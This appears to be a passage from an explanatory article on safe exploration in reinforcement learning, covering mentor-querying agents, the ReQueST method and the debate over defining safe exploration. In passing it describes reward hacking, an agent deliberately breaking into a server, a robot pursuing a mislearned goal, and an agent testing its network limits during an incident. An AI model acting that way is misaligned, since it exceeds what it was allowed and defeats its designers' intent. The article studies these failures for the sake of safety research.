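for some constant $L$. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If the distance is more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, it asks again and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, to improve the proposals.

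Plaut and colleagues prove that over a run of $T$ steps, both the reward lost and the number of questions the agent asks its mentor grow more slowly than $T$. The agent's average performance therefore approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible. They believe this is the first such result for infinitely many states. The total extra risk of catastrophe, not just the average per step, also goes to zero as the planned run gets longer.

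The guarantee takes effect very slowly, though. The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ numbers describe a state. The table shows that expression as a share of all steps, without the bound's constants.

| Numbers needed to describe a state ($n$) | Run of a million steps | Run of a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

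The wheeled robot's position can be described with two numbers, but a camera image takes thousands, so a robot that learned from images would ask a question at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

A further difficulty arises when safe advice becomes fatal a short distance away. Suppose the robot moves 5 centimetres at a time, and the mentor drives forward when it is 6 centimetres from the stairwell but turns away at 4. Driving forward at 4 centimetres would be fatal, although the two positions are only 2 centimetres apart. With distances in metres, $L$ has to be at least 50, and the bound on extra risk grows in proportion to $L$. The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is new.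 Plaut and colleagues describe that as a major open problem.

Finally, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the robot, the guarantee allows the agent the same chance.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

Some people who can't fly a helicopter can still tell a crash from a landing. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use that ability in a method called ReQueST, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, and the AI company DeepMind. People using ReQueST judge behaviour that hasn't happened. Earlier methods for learning from human feedback relied on judgments of what the agent had done, so the agent had to visit a dangerous state before anyone could label it.

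The program first uses existing data to learn a model of how the world responds to actions. It then uses this model to make up short sequences of behaviour, which a user labels step by step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels. When the user is satisfied with the predictions, the agent starts to act, using the world model and the predicted labels to plan ahead.

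The program makes up four kinds of behaviour. The first is behaviour on which the networks disagree, because a label there teaches them most. The second is behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking before the agent has a chance to do it. The third has the lowest predicted reward and supplies examples of danger, and the fourth is as different as possible from anything the user has labelled. Each sequence $\tau$ maximises

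$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is the score for one of the four aims, $p$ is how likely the sequence is under the model of the world, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be.

In the main safety test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It trained in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but began its final test in the upper right, close to it. Agents that had learned from labels on real behaviour had never encountered the trap, and they entered it about 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap, but it reached the goal only roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, according to a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019).

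In the same test, the user could correct a case of reward hacking. The networks' training data had neutral positions at the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, so they predicted that positions beyond the goal would be better still. The program showed those positions to the user, who labelled them neutral. ReQueST also scored well above the older methods in a car-racing game played from images. Leaving out the low-reward sequences hurt most in this game, because the car seldom left the road unless the program searched for ways to make it do so.

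These results come from favourable conditions. The "users" were programs that knew the right labels. On the map, Reddy and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0, so the program could request labels for any position, whether or not the agent could get there. They had designed the task so that this setting should work and strict realism should fail. Imagined behaviour helps only if it shows the danger. If the model's training data included no stairwells, it might predict that the robot would roll on across carpet, and a person would label that as harmless.

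The first stage is itself risky because the models learned from random movements, which can lead into unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that one model can serve many later tasks, so the early harm is spread over all of them. They also suggest learning the model from safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

### What should "safe exploration" cover?

So far safe exploration has meant avoiding harm while learning, but AI safety researchers disagree about whether this definition is right. In machine learning it usually means that the agent makes no harmful mistakes. The best argument for this definition is that engineers can apply it. For example, they can require a self-driving car to complete its training without a collision, use what they know about driving to prevent collisions, and count any that occur.

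Critics argue that what counts as an accident depends on whose intentions are considered. For an engineer, it is any unintended failure, which covers most of AI safety. But if an agent with its own goals deliberately breaks into a server, the agent would not consider that an accident. Preventing only the results that the agent didn't intend makes it more capable without making it safer for anyone else.

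These critics prefer to define safe exploration as improving exploration *across* trials. A robot that looks round the room for furniture before it moves is exploring *within* a trial, and ordinary training encourages this because it raises the score in that same trial. Trying a strange route to improve later trials may lower the current score, so designers have to add this kind of exploration deliberately, through random moves or bonuses. On this view, safe exploration research tries to make those additions less harmful.

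The critics' strongest argument is that better exploration can make an agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a robot has trained in mazes where a green arrow always marked the exit, and it has learned to look for arrows instead of exits. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, a better explorer finds the arrow sooner, and could do so without a single collision. It has no reason to try both the arrow and the exit to see which one its designers wanted.

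Defenders of the usual definition accept that this is a real problem, but think it has so little to do with collisions that it needs another name. They add that current training methods explore across trials using a rule written by people, so the agent's own goals don't affect that exploration, and that an agent unsure what its designers wanted would have a reason to find out. ReQueST does something similar when it requests feedback on behaviour about which its networks disagree. The critics reply that nobody knows which possible goals such an agent should consider, or how to check that it really cares about the answer.

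The distinction between the two kinds of exploration may not last. People learn without dividing their lives into trials, and so does Mentee. A definition limited to exploration across trials also doesn't fit OpenAI's incident of 20 September well, because the agent was testing its network limits to answer its current question. A rule against harmful actions would cover that case regardless of what the agent was trying to learn.

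Another proposal is to judge a learner by its total regret over all its trials. A catastrophe would outweigh everything else in the total, so a learner with low regret would have to be careful and still learn enough to improve. The robot that chases arrows would also count as a failure, since it misses the exit. But regret includes only the harm that the designers put into the reward, so a robot that took the best route across the room but broke a vase could have zero regret.
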